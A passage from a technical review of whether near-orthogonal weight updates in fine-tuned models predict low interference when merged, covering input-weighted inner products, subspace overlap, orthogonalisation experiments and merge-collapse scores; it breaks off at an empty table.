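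With a suitable baseline, weight-space comparisons do detect real differences in training. In Ilharco and colleagues' comparison of image datasets, all the updates started from the same weights, and related tasks stood out with higher cosines. Nikolich and colleagues compared training methods at a single seed. DFT changes SFT by only one factor in the loss, yet its cosine with SFT was 0.57, while RFT, which discards all incorrect solutions, had a cosine of 0.98 with SFT. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-3B. But the difference in training that the cosine detected did not show up in GSM8K scores, where DFT, SFT and RFT all scored between 87% and 88%, with no statistically significant differences.

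Erdogan's experiment would benefit most from a second helpfulness run and a second verbosity run on fresh samples of the data. If the two helpfulness updates had cosines around 0.9 in each block, the near-zero values between helpfulness and verbosity would reflect something real about the two preferences. Those values would mean very little if the two helpfulness updates had cosines of only around 0.05. The learning rates would also have to match, since Erdogan's differed between the preferences and between the methods. In the maths experiment, a tenfold change in learning rate still left a cosine of about 0.55, so a difference in learning rate is unlikely to explain cosines near zero, but it could explain part of the gap between the two methods.

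## The view that updates should be compared by their effect on outputs

A baseline shows how unusual an angle between two updates is, but not whether the angle is the right thing to measure. Some researchers accept that the geometry of updates can be evidence about behaviour and object only to the ordinary inner product, because it counts every weight equally, even weights that no input uses. They start from the condition for disentanglement in the linear approximation, J(x)τ_j = 0 for every input x of task t. The angle between τ_j and τ_t matters only if τ_t is related to the Jacobians of its own task, as Liu and colleagues assume in their argument for OrthoReg. Without that relation, the cosine can mislead in both directions, as it did in the three-weight example, and a linear model shows how training could produce each error.

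### Both errors in a linear model

The simplest network has one output, f(x; θ) = θ·x. Its Jacobian with respect to θ is the input x, so the linear approximation is exact and an update τ changes the output on x by τ·x.

Orthogonal updates can interfere. Suppose the updates are τ₁ = (1, 0) and τ₂ = (0, 1), and (1, 1) is an input of task 1. The first update raises the output on this input by 1, as intended. The second raises it by another 1, so the combined model overshoots by as much as the intended change.

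One could object that training on (1, 1) alone would never produce the update (1, 0), because plain gradient descent moves the weights of this model only along its training inputs. That's true, but a second input is enough to produce it. Suppose that task 1 also contains (1, −1) and that training should raise the output by 1 on both inputs. The update is then

$$\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1)=(1,0).$$

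Task 2's update changes the output by +1 on the first input and by −1 on the second, so the combined model raises the outputs by 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1. The inner product τ₁·τ₂ averages these two errors to zero.

For the opposite error, let τ₁ = (1, 0, 10) and τ₂ = (0, 1, 10). Their inner product is 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 0.99. If task 1's only input is (1, 0, 0) and task 2's is (0, 1, 0), then

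$$\tau_2\cdot(1,0,0)=0,\qquad \tau_1\cdot(0,1,0)=0,$$

and there is no interference at all. The similarity comes entirely from the third weight, which neither input reaches.

Gradient descent on these inputs would not change the third weight, but weight decay would. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and two runs with the same settings would shrink an unused weight by the same amount. A shared feature of the training prompts, such as a fixed opening instruction, could have a similar effect if the prompts that matter later don't contain it.

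### Weighting the inner product by the inputs

The natural repair is to compare what the updates do to outputs. Average the product of the two output changes over the inputs of a task t:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau_1\cdot x)(\tau_2\cdot x)\big]=\tau_1^\top\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,\tau_2=\tau_1^\top\Sigma_t\,\tau_2 .$$

The entry of Σ_t in row k and column l is the average product of the k-th and l-th entries of the input. If the inputs average to zero, Σ_t is their covariance matrix. For a layer with many outputs, the same steps give the trace of ΔW₁ Σ_t ΔW₂ᵀ.

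If Σ_t is a multiple of the identity, meaning the inputs are equally large on average in every direction, the weighted inner product is a multiple of the ordinary one, and ordinary orthogonality is the right test of whether the two output changes are uncorrelated. Otherwise, directions in which the inputs are larger count for more, and directions that no input uses don't count at all. In the example with a cosine of 0.99, Σ over both inputs is a diagonal matrix with entries ½, ½ and 0. The weighted inner product is 0, which correctly shows that the output changes are uncorrelated.

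The weighting does nothing for the first example. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have Σ₁ equal to the identity, so the weighted inner product is the ordinary one, which is 0, and the outputs are still wrong. A zero here means that the two changes are unrelated on average, whereas disentanglement requires that the second update cause no change. The size of the unwanted change depends on the second update alone:

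$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau_2\cdot x)^2\big]=\tau_2^\top\Sigma_1\,\tau_2 ,$$

which is 1 in the example.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, builds a theory of forgetting on half of this quantity. Continual learning means training one model on several tasks in turn, and the usual problem is that learning task B damages performance on task A. Störk considers a network whose features stay frozen while a final linear layer learns, with squared error as the loss. If the model fits task A as well as possible and training on B then moves the weights by Δ, the loss on A rises by exactly

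$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma_A\,\Delta .$$

This is zero only if Δ lies in the null space of Σ_A, the set of directions orthogonal to every input of task A. The same formula applies to updates trained separately from the same starting weights and then added, with Δ as the sum of the other tasks' updates.

Störk calls updates Σ-orthogonal when each lies in the null space of every other task's Σ, and describes ordinary orthogonality as the special case in which Σ is a multiple of the identity. These two statements are inconsistent. If Σ is a nonzero multiple of the identity, the inputs span every direction and the null space contains only the zero vector, so no nonzero update is harmless. Ordinary orthogonality is a special case of the weaker condition τ₁ᵀΣτ₂ = 0.

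The difference matters for preferences that share prompts, such as helpfulness and brevity. The null-space condition is too strict for them, but their updates could still satisfy the weaker condition. The changes the two updates make to the outputs would then be perpendicular on average.

In a deep network, J(x) takes the place of the input, and the weighted inner product becomes the average of (J(x)τ₁)·(J(x)τ₂). The corresponding Σ would be far too large to store, with a row and a column for every weight, but two Jacobian-vector products per prompt are enough to compute the average without it. Tangent-space DPO already computes such products at every training step. For Erdogan's updates, one could therefore report the cosine between output changes alongside the cosine between the weight updates, with little extra computation.

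### What the inputs add in practice

Comparing updates by their effect on outputs matters mainly when inputs are much larger in some directions than in others, as real inputs often are. Störk split a small dataset of handwritten digits into five tasks, each to tell two digits apart, and passed the images through a frozen network with 300 random features. For each task, nearly all of the features' size lay in about two of the 300 directions. An update could point almost anywhere in the remaining space and hardly affect the task, but an ordinary cosine counts those directions as much as any others.

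Störk also tested the weighting on model merging. The tasks were five versions of the same digit-recognition problem, each with the images rotated by a different angle, and five separately trained output layers had to become one. A plain average of their weights reached 73.0% accuracy. A method that resolves disagreements in sign weight by weight reached 69.4%. Using each task's Σ, with the formula

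$$w=\Big(\sum_t\Sigma_t\Big)^{+}\sum_t\Sigma_t\,w_t$$

(the plus sign marks a generalised inverse), brought accuracy to 88.5%, close to the 90.3% of the separate layers.

This large gain isn't evidence that angles in the weighted geometry predict anything. For squared error, the formula gives the same solution as training on all five datasets together, so the gain shows how much of the data's information Σ retains. The gain vanished on a harder dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes and was split into ten tasks. The weighted merge had the lowest total interference by Störk's formula, 2.02 against 3.75 for the plain average, but its accuracy was slightly lower, 94.4% against 95.7%. During evaluation, the model could choose only among the current task's ten classes, so many of the output changes that Störk's formula counts could not affect the answer. Comparing updates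 by their effect on outputs therefore also requires deciding which outputs matter.

Text raises a more serious difficulty. Störk fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on news, film reviews, encyclopaedia articles and tweets, one after another. A controller compared each new domain's inputs with those of earlier domains, and protected the earlier domains only if the inputs overlapped little. But all English text shares much of its basic structure, so the overlaps were mostly high (0.71, 0.56 and 0.28 along the sequence) whether or not the domains required conflicting outputs. The controller therefore often classified the domains as similar and switched the protection off. In the longer of two training set-ups, forgetting was 1.20 with the controller, 1.21 with no protection and 1.14 with protection always on. These are single runs, so the differences could partly be noise.

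What the overlap of inputs leaves out is the target, meaning the output that each task rewards. A measure that includes it is the first-order change that an update τ causes in an earlier task's loss L_u:

$$\nabla L_u\cdot\tau .$$

By this measure, Störk found that film reviews and news helped each other, as did film reviews and tweets, but film reviews and encyclopaedia articles conflicted. On Pythia-410M, a somewhat larger language model, Störk removed only the part of each training step that would have raised the loss on an earlier domain. This reduced forgetting from 0.324 to 0.206 on average over three seeds, while protecting the earlier domains' subspaces unconditionally reduced it only to 0.319.

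A measure based on prompts alone could not distinguish helpfulness from brevity if both use the same prompts. The first-order effect of the brevity update on the helpfulness loss could distinguish them, because that loss depends on which answers people preferred. However, gains and losses on individual pairs of answers can still cancel out.

### Comparing singular directions without data

People who merge published models often don't have the training data. They can still get some information about the inputs from the updates themselves. Under plain gradient descent, every row of ΔW_t is approximately a mixture of the vectors h_i that entered the matrix during training on task t. If another task's update leaves all these inputs alone, so that ΔW_j h_i = 0 for every i, it follows that

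$$\Delta W_j\,\Delta W_t^\top=0 ,$$

which means that the input directions of the two updates are perpendicular. The overlap between the updates' strongest input directions is thus a rough substitute for a comparison with the inputs themselves. It can miss interference, because an input that the model already handled correctly has a gradient near zero and leaves almost no trace in the update. Another task's update can still disturb the output on it.

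Comparing directions also avoids some of the cancellation that can hide a relationship from the cosine. Let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular output directions, v₁ and v₂ perpendicular input directions, all of length 1, and consider the updates

$$\Delta W_1=2u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top,\qquad \Delta W_2=u_1v_1^\top-2u_2v_2^\top .$$

Their inner product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. But they respond to the same inputs and change the output along the same directions, so the subspace overlap is 1 on both sides.

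Singular task interference, which Crisostomi uses as a heuristic measure, extends this comparison to any number of tasks. For each layer, it scores how much the singular directions of different tasks' updates overlap, giving more weight to stronger directions. The score is zero if the directions of different tasks are all perpendicular. The two updates above would get a positive score despite their cosine of 0. Crisostomi's merging method reduces this interference by making the tasks' singular directions more nearly perpendicular before adding the updates. However, the score is computed without inputs or targets, so it also counts a direction as interference if two tasks share it because both need it.

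Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, reports both cosines and subspace overlaps for the same updates. Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on the eight image tasks familiar from task arithmetic and compared the 16 strongest input directions of each pair of updates, averaged over 53 weight matrices. Some of the pairs show how the measures differ:

| Pair of tasks | Cosine | Input overlap |
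|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) | 0.214 | 0.338 |
| Two satellite and aerial datasets (EuroSAT and RESISC45) | 0.104 | 0.272 |
| Cars and scenes (SUN397) | 0.074 | 0.209 |
| Handwritten digits and textures (DTD) | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| Average over all 28 pairs | 0.083 | 0.179 |
| Random updates | 0 | 0.018 |

The overlap averages about ten times its chance level, and even the least related pair has seven times the chance level. Xia concludes that fine-tuning on unrelated datasets does not produce independent updates, although the updates' cosines make them look nearly orthogonal.

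The overlap of 0.179 and the cosine of 0.083 can't be compared directly, because the overlap is an average of squared cosines and the two measures have different chance levels. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that the cosine misses half of the similarity. For random 768 by 768 matrices, a typical cosine is about 0.0013, and 0.083 is roughly 64 times that. Measured against chance, the cosine is the more striking of the two. The two measures have a correlation of 0.84 across the 28 pairs, so pairs of tasks with a high cosine mostly have a high overlap too. There are exceptions, however. Cars and scenes have the same cosine as digits and textures, but their input overlap is more than 50% higher.

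Xia has no baseline from two runs of the same task. In Altaf's language models, the output directions of two such runs overlapped by 0.26 to 0.51, so a figure of 0.179 could be close to the practical maximum or well below it.

### Whether shared directions are contested

A high overlap shows that two updates respond to the same inputs, but not that they do damage there. Xia tested for damage by deleting the shared parts. For each weight matrix in a task's update, Joint Null-Space Projection takes the 16 strongest input directions of each of the other seven tasks and removes everything in their span. The trimmed updates keep about 78% of their length on average. Their sum reached 89.45% accuracy over the eight tasks, compared with 75.23% for the untrimmed sum with the best common scaling factor.

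This supports the idea that the updates interfere with each other in their shared directions. But a cruder version that removes only the 16 strongest input directions of the summed update reached 86.51%, so about four fifths of the gain doesn't require knowing which tasks overlap.

The overlaps also don't show which tasks a merge harms. Handwritten digits and house numbers have the highest overlap of any pair, but the untrimmed sum does best on these two tasks, with 97% and 83%. The comparison is a bit unfair because digits are easier to classify than textures or scenes, but it does show that the pair with the highest overlap isn't necessarily the one harmed most.

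The clearest counterexample comes from a language model, RoBERTa-large. Xia applied the same projection to eight versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different language-understanding task. Their average overlap was 0.142, about nine times chance and slightly lower than for the image models. Without scaling, the projected sum scored 31.4 and the untrimmed sum scored 39.8, so removing the shared directions made the merge worse. With its usual scaling factor, the untrimmed sum scored 59.7. Perhaps the shared directions carried something that all the language tasks needed, as Xia suggests, but differences in architecture and training could also explain the result. Similar overlap accompanied collisions in the image models but apparently not in RoBERTa-large, so overlap alone can't measure interference.

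### The same problem in hidden states

Ying and colleagues found that near-orthogonal updates led to almost the same predictions of brain activity, and they recommend comparing updates by the activations they produce. This avoids the arbitrary differences between seeds but still requires a measure of similarity, which is usually cosine again. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well cosine similarity works for hidden states.

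They gave three chat models 30 personas, which varied in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and recorded hidden states over 600 dialogues per model. They then tried several ways to identify the persona from a hidden state. One was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each persona. Another was to find the most similar hidden states by cosine similarity and see which personas they belonged to. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a state with the right persona above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

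| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine between whole hidden states | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine within 10 directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine within the 10 directions of greatest variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The hidden states contained much more information about the persona than their cosines reflected. Restricting the cosine to ten directions that the probe relied on closed most of the gap, while restricting it to the ten directions in which the states varied most widened the gap slightly. The persona information evidently lies outside the directions that dominate the cosine.

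It is unsurprising that the probe has some advantage, because only the probe learns from labelled examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that probes routinely beat distance measures. The gap also depends on the material. For single sentences from film reviews, sorted into five grades of sentiment, the probe's directions improved the cosine by only 0.013 in one model and made it worse in the other two. Even when a persona can be read from a hidden state, the model may not use that information when it writes.

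The study concerns activations, so it doesn't show how often cosines between weight updates mislead. But it does expose a weakness in the input-weighted inner product, which gives the most weight to directions in which the inputs are largest. In these dialogues, the directions of greatest variance were poor indicators of the persona. A brevity update could cause a large, harmless change along such a direction and a small change along a direction that determines whether the answer is helpful. The weighted measure would mostly reflect the harmless change unless one first restricted the outputs to those relevant to helpfulness.

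### Data, distance and the choice of inputs

The ordinary cosine requires only the weights of the starting model and the two fine-tuned models. Measures based on outputs also require a sample of inputs for each task, and often the preferred answers. This is practical for a single layer. An MLP matrix in Erdogan's model that receives 8,192 numbers has a Σ with about 67 million entries, which one can estimate by running prompts through the model. But later layers can amplify a small change in that layer's output or suppress a large one, so the size of the change may not reflect how much the model's answer changes.

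The measures also become unreliable as the weights move away from those at which they were computed. Störk compared predicted forgetting with measured forgetting in small networks in which all layers were trained. In shallow networks the correlation was about 0.93 to 0.95 up to moderate learning rates, but in deeper ones it fell as low as 0.2 to 0.4. If curvature explains why Erdogan's ordinary DPO updates combine badly at full strength, slopes measured at the starting weights could not have predicted this.

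Störk's remedy is to average the curvature of task A's loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. At a learning rate of 0.4, this raised the correlation to 1.00 at every depth, from between 0.77 and 0.87. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the average comes from measuring task A's loss at points along that line, which is nearly the same as measuring the forgetting itself.

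Updates can also be compared by their effect on outputs alone. Störk shows that if a model has fully learned task A with the usual loss for predicting tokens, its later forgetting equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new predictions on task A's inputs. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result holds for any architecture and any size of update, but it tests behaviour and does not involve the geometry of the updates. The geometric measures are more useful before anyone has built the combined model, or for finding the layer where two updates interfere.

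All of these measures, including the purely behavioural one, depend on the chosen inputs. In the example with a cosine of 0.99, neither input used the third weight, and the updates did not interfere. If the input (0, 0, 1) is added to task 1, task 2's update changes the output on it by 10, so the same updates now interfere. Störk therefore recommends estimating Σ on the inputs the model will receive in use, not on the training mixture. Nobody has a complete list of those inputs for a general chat model, and a brevity update that leaves helpfulness unchanged on everyday questions may still cut necessary steps from a mathematical proof.

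## Whether orthogonal updates avoid interference when combined

Researchers can test whether near-orthogonality matters by changing the angle between updates, combining them and observing how the model behaves. Such experiments could support three claims. Orthogonality might be *helpful*, so that updates with lower cosines combine better, all else being equal. It might be *sufficient*, so that orthogonal updates always combine well. Or it might be *necessary*, so that only orthogonal updates combine well. A developer who lowers cosines before merging only needs orthogonality to be helpful, but anyone who infers from a near-zero cosine that two behaviours won't interfere needs it to be sufficient.

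### Raising and lowering the cosine

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, changed the cosines between finished updates while trying to preserve what each update does on its own. Their method subtracts a single vector δ from every update. Gradient descent, starting from δ = 0, minimises

$$\text{average of } |\cos(\tau_i-\delta,\;\tau_j-\delta)| \;+\; \alpha\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

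The first term brings the updates closer to orthogonal, and the second keeps δ small so that the single-task models barely change. The method needs no training data. Xiong and colleagues applied it to CLIP updates for the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. They then reversed the first term, so that δ made the updates more alike. The table shows average accuracies in per cent.

| Updates | ViT-B/32, single-task | ViT-B/32, merged | ViT-L/14, single-task | ViT-L/14, merged |
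|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8 | 69.1 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| Lower cosines | 90.9 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 87.5 |
| Higher cosines | 90.6 | 31.8 | 94.4 | 55.5 |

The single-task models performed equally well throughout, unlike many trained with OrthoReg. But the merged models with higher cosines did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning (48.0% and 64.5%). McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, calls this direct causal evidence that the cosine drives merge quality.

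The theory behind the method doesn't predict the collapse. Xiong and colleagues estimate the loss that merging adds on task i as

$$G_i \approx \sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j\,\nabla L_i\cdot\tau_j \;\approx\; k_i\sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j\,\tau_i\cdot\tau_j ,\qquad k_i<0 ,$$

where the λ's are scaling factors. The second step replaces the gradient of task i's loss with a negative multiple of the task's own update, because training moves the weights against the gradient. Orthogonal updates make this estimate zero, which is the argument for orthogonality. But if the cosines are positive, the estimate is negative, meaning that the other tasks' updates *reduce* the loss on task i. By this formula, higher cosines should have improved the merged model. The harm must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the curvature that matters more the further the weights move.

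Raising the cosines does move the merged weights further. If K updates have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{K+K(K-1)\,c}\, .$$

For eight updates, this is 2.8 when c = 0 and 6 when c = 0.5.

The single-task check doesn't remove this confound, because a single-task model contains δ once, whereas the merged model contains it eight times, multiplied by the scaling factor. The smallest factor in Xiong and colleagues' search was 0.3, so if they kept to that range in the reversed test, the merged model contained δ at least 2.4 times. A vector that does no harm at its original size may do a lot at 2.4 times that size. Subtracting 2.4δ from a single-task model would test this. If that model also collapsed, the merged model's collapse could be due to the size of the change rather than a conflict between tasks.

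In an idealised case, the method changes nothing except the scaling factor. Suppose that all updates are equally long and every pair has the same cosine. By symmetry, gradient descent moves δ along the average update. If δ is a times that average, the sum becomes

$$\sum_i(\tau_i-\delta)=(1-a)\sum_i\tau_i .$$

Lowering or raising the cosines then has exactly the same effect as lowering or raising the scaling factor. Real updates differ in length and in their cosines, so the method does more than this. Still, Xiong and colleagues found that it performed about as well as plain addition at scaling factors up to 0.2 and much better above that, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from a shorter sum.

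There is also a good reason why lower cosines could help even with the best scaling factor. Write each update as τ_i = s + p_i, where all tasks share s and the parts p_i are specific to each task. The merged update is then

$$\lambda\sum_i\tau_i=\lambda K\,s+\lambda\sum_i p_i .$$

When K task updates are added together and scaled by λ, the part they share keeps its original strength only if λ = 1/K, but the task-specific parts keep theirs only if λ = 1. With eight tasks and λ = 0.3, the model gets 2.4 times the shared part and 0.3 times each specific part. If the updates have no shared part, this conflict doesn't arise, and λ = 1 suits every task.

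Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, found a similar pattern for LoRA adapters. Their method, DO-Merging, makes a separate small change to each adapter to bring the adapters closer to orthogonal. It also merges the lengths and directions of the updates' columns separately, so that adapters with large weights don't dominate. On the same eight tasks, orthogonalising alone raised merged accuracy from 74.06% to 76.90% on ViT-B/32 and from 79.80% to 83.02% on ViT-L/14, while single-task performance stayed stable. Reversing the optimisation, so that the adapters became less orthogonal, made the merged model much worse. But they checked single-task performance only for the orthogonalised adapters, and the reversed ones may have become worse at their own tasks.

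The confound with length may be even stronger here. For adapters W_i with changes δ_i, Zheng and colleagues write the orthogonality loss as a sum over all i and j, including i = j. If one reads its products as inner products, it simplifies to

$$\sum_i\sum_j (W_i+\delta_i)\cdot(W_j+\delta_j)=\Big\lVert\sum_i (W_i+\delta_i)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Minimising this loss shortens the sum, and reversing the loss lengthens it. The method applies the loss to the LoRA factors A and B separately, so it affects the length of the merged update only indirectly. Length still clearly matters in these experiments. On ViT-L/14, handling lengths separately without orthogonalising reached 83.20%, slightly more than orthogonalising alone.

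Zheng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that orthogonalising reduces the number of weights at which two updates have opposite signs. This can't be the general explanation, because if all entries have the same size, orthogonal updates have opposite signs at exactly half of the weights and parallel updates at none.

### Exact orthogonality and later layers

If a lower cosine always helped, exact orthogonality should be better still. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested this in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They trained 30 adapters, each on a different visual concept, and merged all 435 pairs. Their method, orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout, randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to one of the two adapters and discards what the other adapter would have added there:

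$$Wh+2\,m_1\odot(\Delta W_1h)+2\,m_2\odot(\Delta W_2h).$$

Here h is the layer's input, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the masks m₁ and m₂ consist of zeros and ones and never overlap. The factor of 2 makes up for the discarded half. Because the masks don't overlap, the adapters' contributions are orthogonal for every input. Their masked weight updates are orthogonal too, because no row is non-zero in both. Having no non-zero rows in common is a much stronger condition than a cosine of zero, which can also result from positive and negative terms cancelling.

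Because discarding half of an adapter's output could itself change the images, Zhang and colleagues added a control that discards half of each adapter's output independently, so that the two contributions still overlap. Five people compared 1,740 pairs of images for each pair of methods and chose the image that better represented both concepts. By majority vote, orthogonal masks beat the control in 52.7% of cases. Plain addition beat the orthogonal masks in 81.3% and the control in 84.0%. Five automatic measures of image quality ranked the methods in the same order, with a tiny gap between the orthogonal masks and the control.

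Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality alone does not cleanly separate the concepts (what they call "semantic disentanglement"). There may still be a small benefit, because 52.7% would be about 2.3 standard errors above 50% if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since the same 30 concepts recur.

The experiment is a weaker objection to the geometric view than it first appears, because LoRA adapters from separate runs are often nearly orthogonal already. If these were, the masks had little to remove, and the experiment compared exact orthogonality with near-orthogonality. It shows that making contributions exactly orthogonal doesn't guarantee a better combination, but it doesn't show how well strongly aligned adapters would combine.

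Exact orthogonality at one layer also doesn't last. The next layer receives the sum of both contributions and can mix them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, demonstrated such mixing for activation directions, which are directions in the residual stream and not in the weights. They took two orthogonal directions r and v, both linked to a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Removing v from a hidden state x leaves the strength of r unchanged at that point, because

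$$r\cdot\big(x-(v\cdot x)\,v\big)=r\cdot x\quad\text{if } r\cdot v=0 .$$

When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two orthogonal directions throughout Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between the hidden state and the other direction fell in later layers. Removing a direction also shortens the hidden state, but that alone would increase the size of this cosine, so the drop must come from what later layers compute.

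For example, suppose a hidden state has strength a = 1 along r and b = 1 along v, and the next block adds max(0, a + b − 1) along r. The block then adds 1, which raises the strength along r to 2. Without v, b is 0, so the block adds nothing and the strength along r stays at 1.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. Two directions have *representational independence* if, at every layer considered, removing either one leaves the cosine between the hidden state and the other unchanged:

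$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},r\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v},r\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},v\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r},v\big).$$

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state at layer l, and the subscript marks the removed direction. Orthogonality depends only on the two vectors, while representational independence also depends on the model and the prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in these cosines while searching for directions, and found pairs that barely affected each other. So independent directions exist, but choosing orthogonal ones was not enough to find them.

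Both original directions were linked to the same behaviour, so a dependence between them is less surprising than one between, say, helpfulness and brevity. The experiment also involves no weight updates, but it is relevant to them because two updates can change activations along orthogonal directions in one layer and still interact in later layers.

### Whether size or disagreement predicts collapse

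McClendon studied updates that were nearly orthogonal even though nothing in training forced them to be. He used reinforcement learning to train rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks in simulated apps. He trained one specialist on tasks of difficulty 1, another on difficulty 2, and a joint model on both. The specialists' updates had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape.

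McClendon merged the specialists in two ways. TIES resolves sign conflicts separately for each weight, while RAM+ averages the weights that both specialists changed and amplifies those that only one changed. The table shows results on 168 new tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | – |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 12.5 | 0.379 |
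| Difficulty-2 specialist | 13.7 | 0.523 |
| Joint training | 16.1 | 0.539 |
| Specialists merged with RAM+ | 15.5 | 0.459 |
| Specialists merged with TIES | 14.3 | 0.446 |

Judged by completed tasks, these near-orthogonal updates combined without obvious damage. None of the differences McClendon tested between trained models on that measure is statistically significant, and the RAM+ merge completed only one task fewer than the joint model. But both merges passed a significantly smaller share of tests than the difficulty-2 specialist did. McClendon warns against treating this as lost capability, because the ranking reverses on completed tasks and each model comes from a single run. The result still deserves some weight, since the share of tests passed was also the training reward. However, it could have a cause other than interference. Both merging methods come close to averaging here, so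 they apply each specialist's update at roughly half strength, which could explain the lower share of tests passed.

The low cosine doesn't show that the specialists learned separate skills either. On difficulty-1 tasks, the original model completed 15.8%, the difficulty-1 specialist 31.6%, and the difficulty-2 specialist 29.8%, which is one task fewer. McClendon's upper reference point for the cosine, about 0.8, comes from two checkpoints of the same run, which share training history. Two separate runs on the same tasks would be a better comparison, and in Nikolich and colleagues' maths experiment such runs had cosines as low as 0.07.

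During training, the cosine between the updates of McClendon's specialists rose from 0.002 to 0.103, while the updates became about four times as long. If this is typical, merges with higher cosines will often involve longer updates too, so an apparent effect of the angle could be an effect of length.

The best evidence that length matters comes from *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 22 merges from four families of language models. In seven, accuracy fell more than 10 points below the base model's or perplexity rose above 100. The other 15 stayed within one point of the base model or improved on it. By default, Lee and colleagues merge only the MLP blocks and leave the attention blocks at their starting values.

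To predict collapse before merging, they compute how much the specialists' updates differ at each weight. The interference I is the variance of the updates across specialists, averaged over the weights. The score is

$$c\,\sqrt{I/K}\, ,$$

where K is the number of specialists and c, usually 1/K, is the factor that multiplies their average update. A score above 0.0019 flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges.

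Although this looks like a measure of disagreement, it depends mostly on size. For two updates of equal length ℓ over n weights, with c = ½, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\ell}{4\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1-\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2)}\, .$$

Lowering the cosine from 0.5 to 0 raises the score by only 41%, while doubling the length of both updates doubles the score. For a given length, orthogonal updates score as more dangerous than similar ones, which is the opposite of what the geometric view suggests.

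Lee and colleagues' comparison of alternative measures helps separate the updates' size from their disagreement. Incoherence, which is interference divided by the updates' average squared size, measures disagreement alone. Merges with higher incoherence tended to be the harmless ones, and measures based on conflicts of sign showed the same pattern. The average squared size, which ignores disagreement, separated the harmless merges from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98.

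They did not test the cosine by name, but for two updates of equal length, incoherence is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big).$$

Ranking such pairs by cosine therefore gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by incoherence. Incoherence also rises with the number of specialists. For orthogonal updates of equal length, it is 0.5 with two specialists and 0.875 with eight. All seven collapses involved only two specialists, which could explain why incoherence was anti-predictive. The result is therefore weak evidence that a high cosine is a warning sign, as the claim that orthogonality helps would suggest. Disagreement between updates predicted collapse poorly in these merges, and whatever cosine might add, update size accounted for nearly all of the predictive power.

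Lee and colleagues also turned a harmless merge into a damaging one by training the models further. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. Merging the two after a billion tokens each did no harm. They then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each model improved on its own kind of text, but the new merge scored 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the base model. The two kinds of text were the same in both merges, so how related they are can't explain the change.

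Shrinking an update can also prevent a collapse. Merging a maths specialist with a code specialist lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 49.5%. Multiplying the merged update by 0.022 brought accuracy back to 68.1% without changing any angle. An update this small leaves almost the base model, so the merge is hardly successful, but the result shows that orthogonality isn't needed to prevent the collapse.

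The evidence that the score predicts merge outcomes is encouraging but limited. Lee and colleagues predicted 14 outcomes in advance and got 12 right. Predicting a harmless merge every time would have got nine right. Four of the five collapses above the threshold involved a Qwen code specialist, so we don't know how well the threshold works for other kinds of model.

### Which claims survive

A merge can fail when the updates hardly differ, as in one of the two collapses that the score missed. Lee and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B Coder with Coder-Instruct, two versions of the same code model, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 39.3%. The score for this pair was 22 times lower than the score for the maths and code specialists. If the updates in both pairs have similar lengths, the formula implies a cosine above 0.99 between the Coder and Coder-Instruct updates.

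Averaging two nearly identical updates and halving the result is almost the same as adding half of one update, so conflict between tasks is unlikely to have caused this collapse. Apparently, moving the MLP blocks halfway towards the code model without moving the attention blocks was enough to break the model.

By the same reasoning, the updates of Tulu-3, a chat model, and its DPO version are also nearly parallel. Merging those two raised accuracy from the base model's 59.3% to 64.5%. Together with Erdogan's preference updates, these pairs fill every combination of angle and outcome:

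| | Combined well | Combined badly |
|---|---|---|
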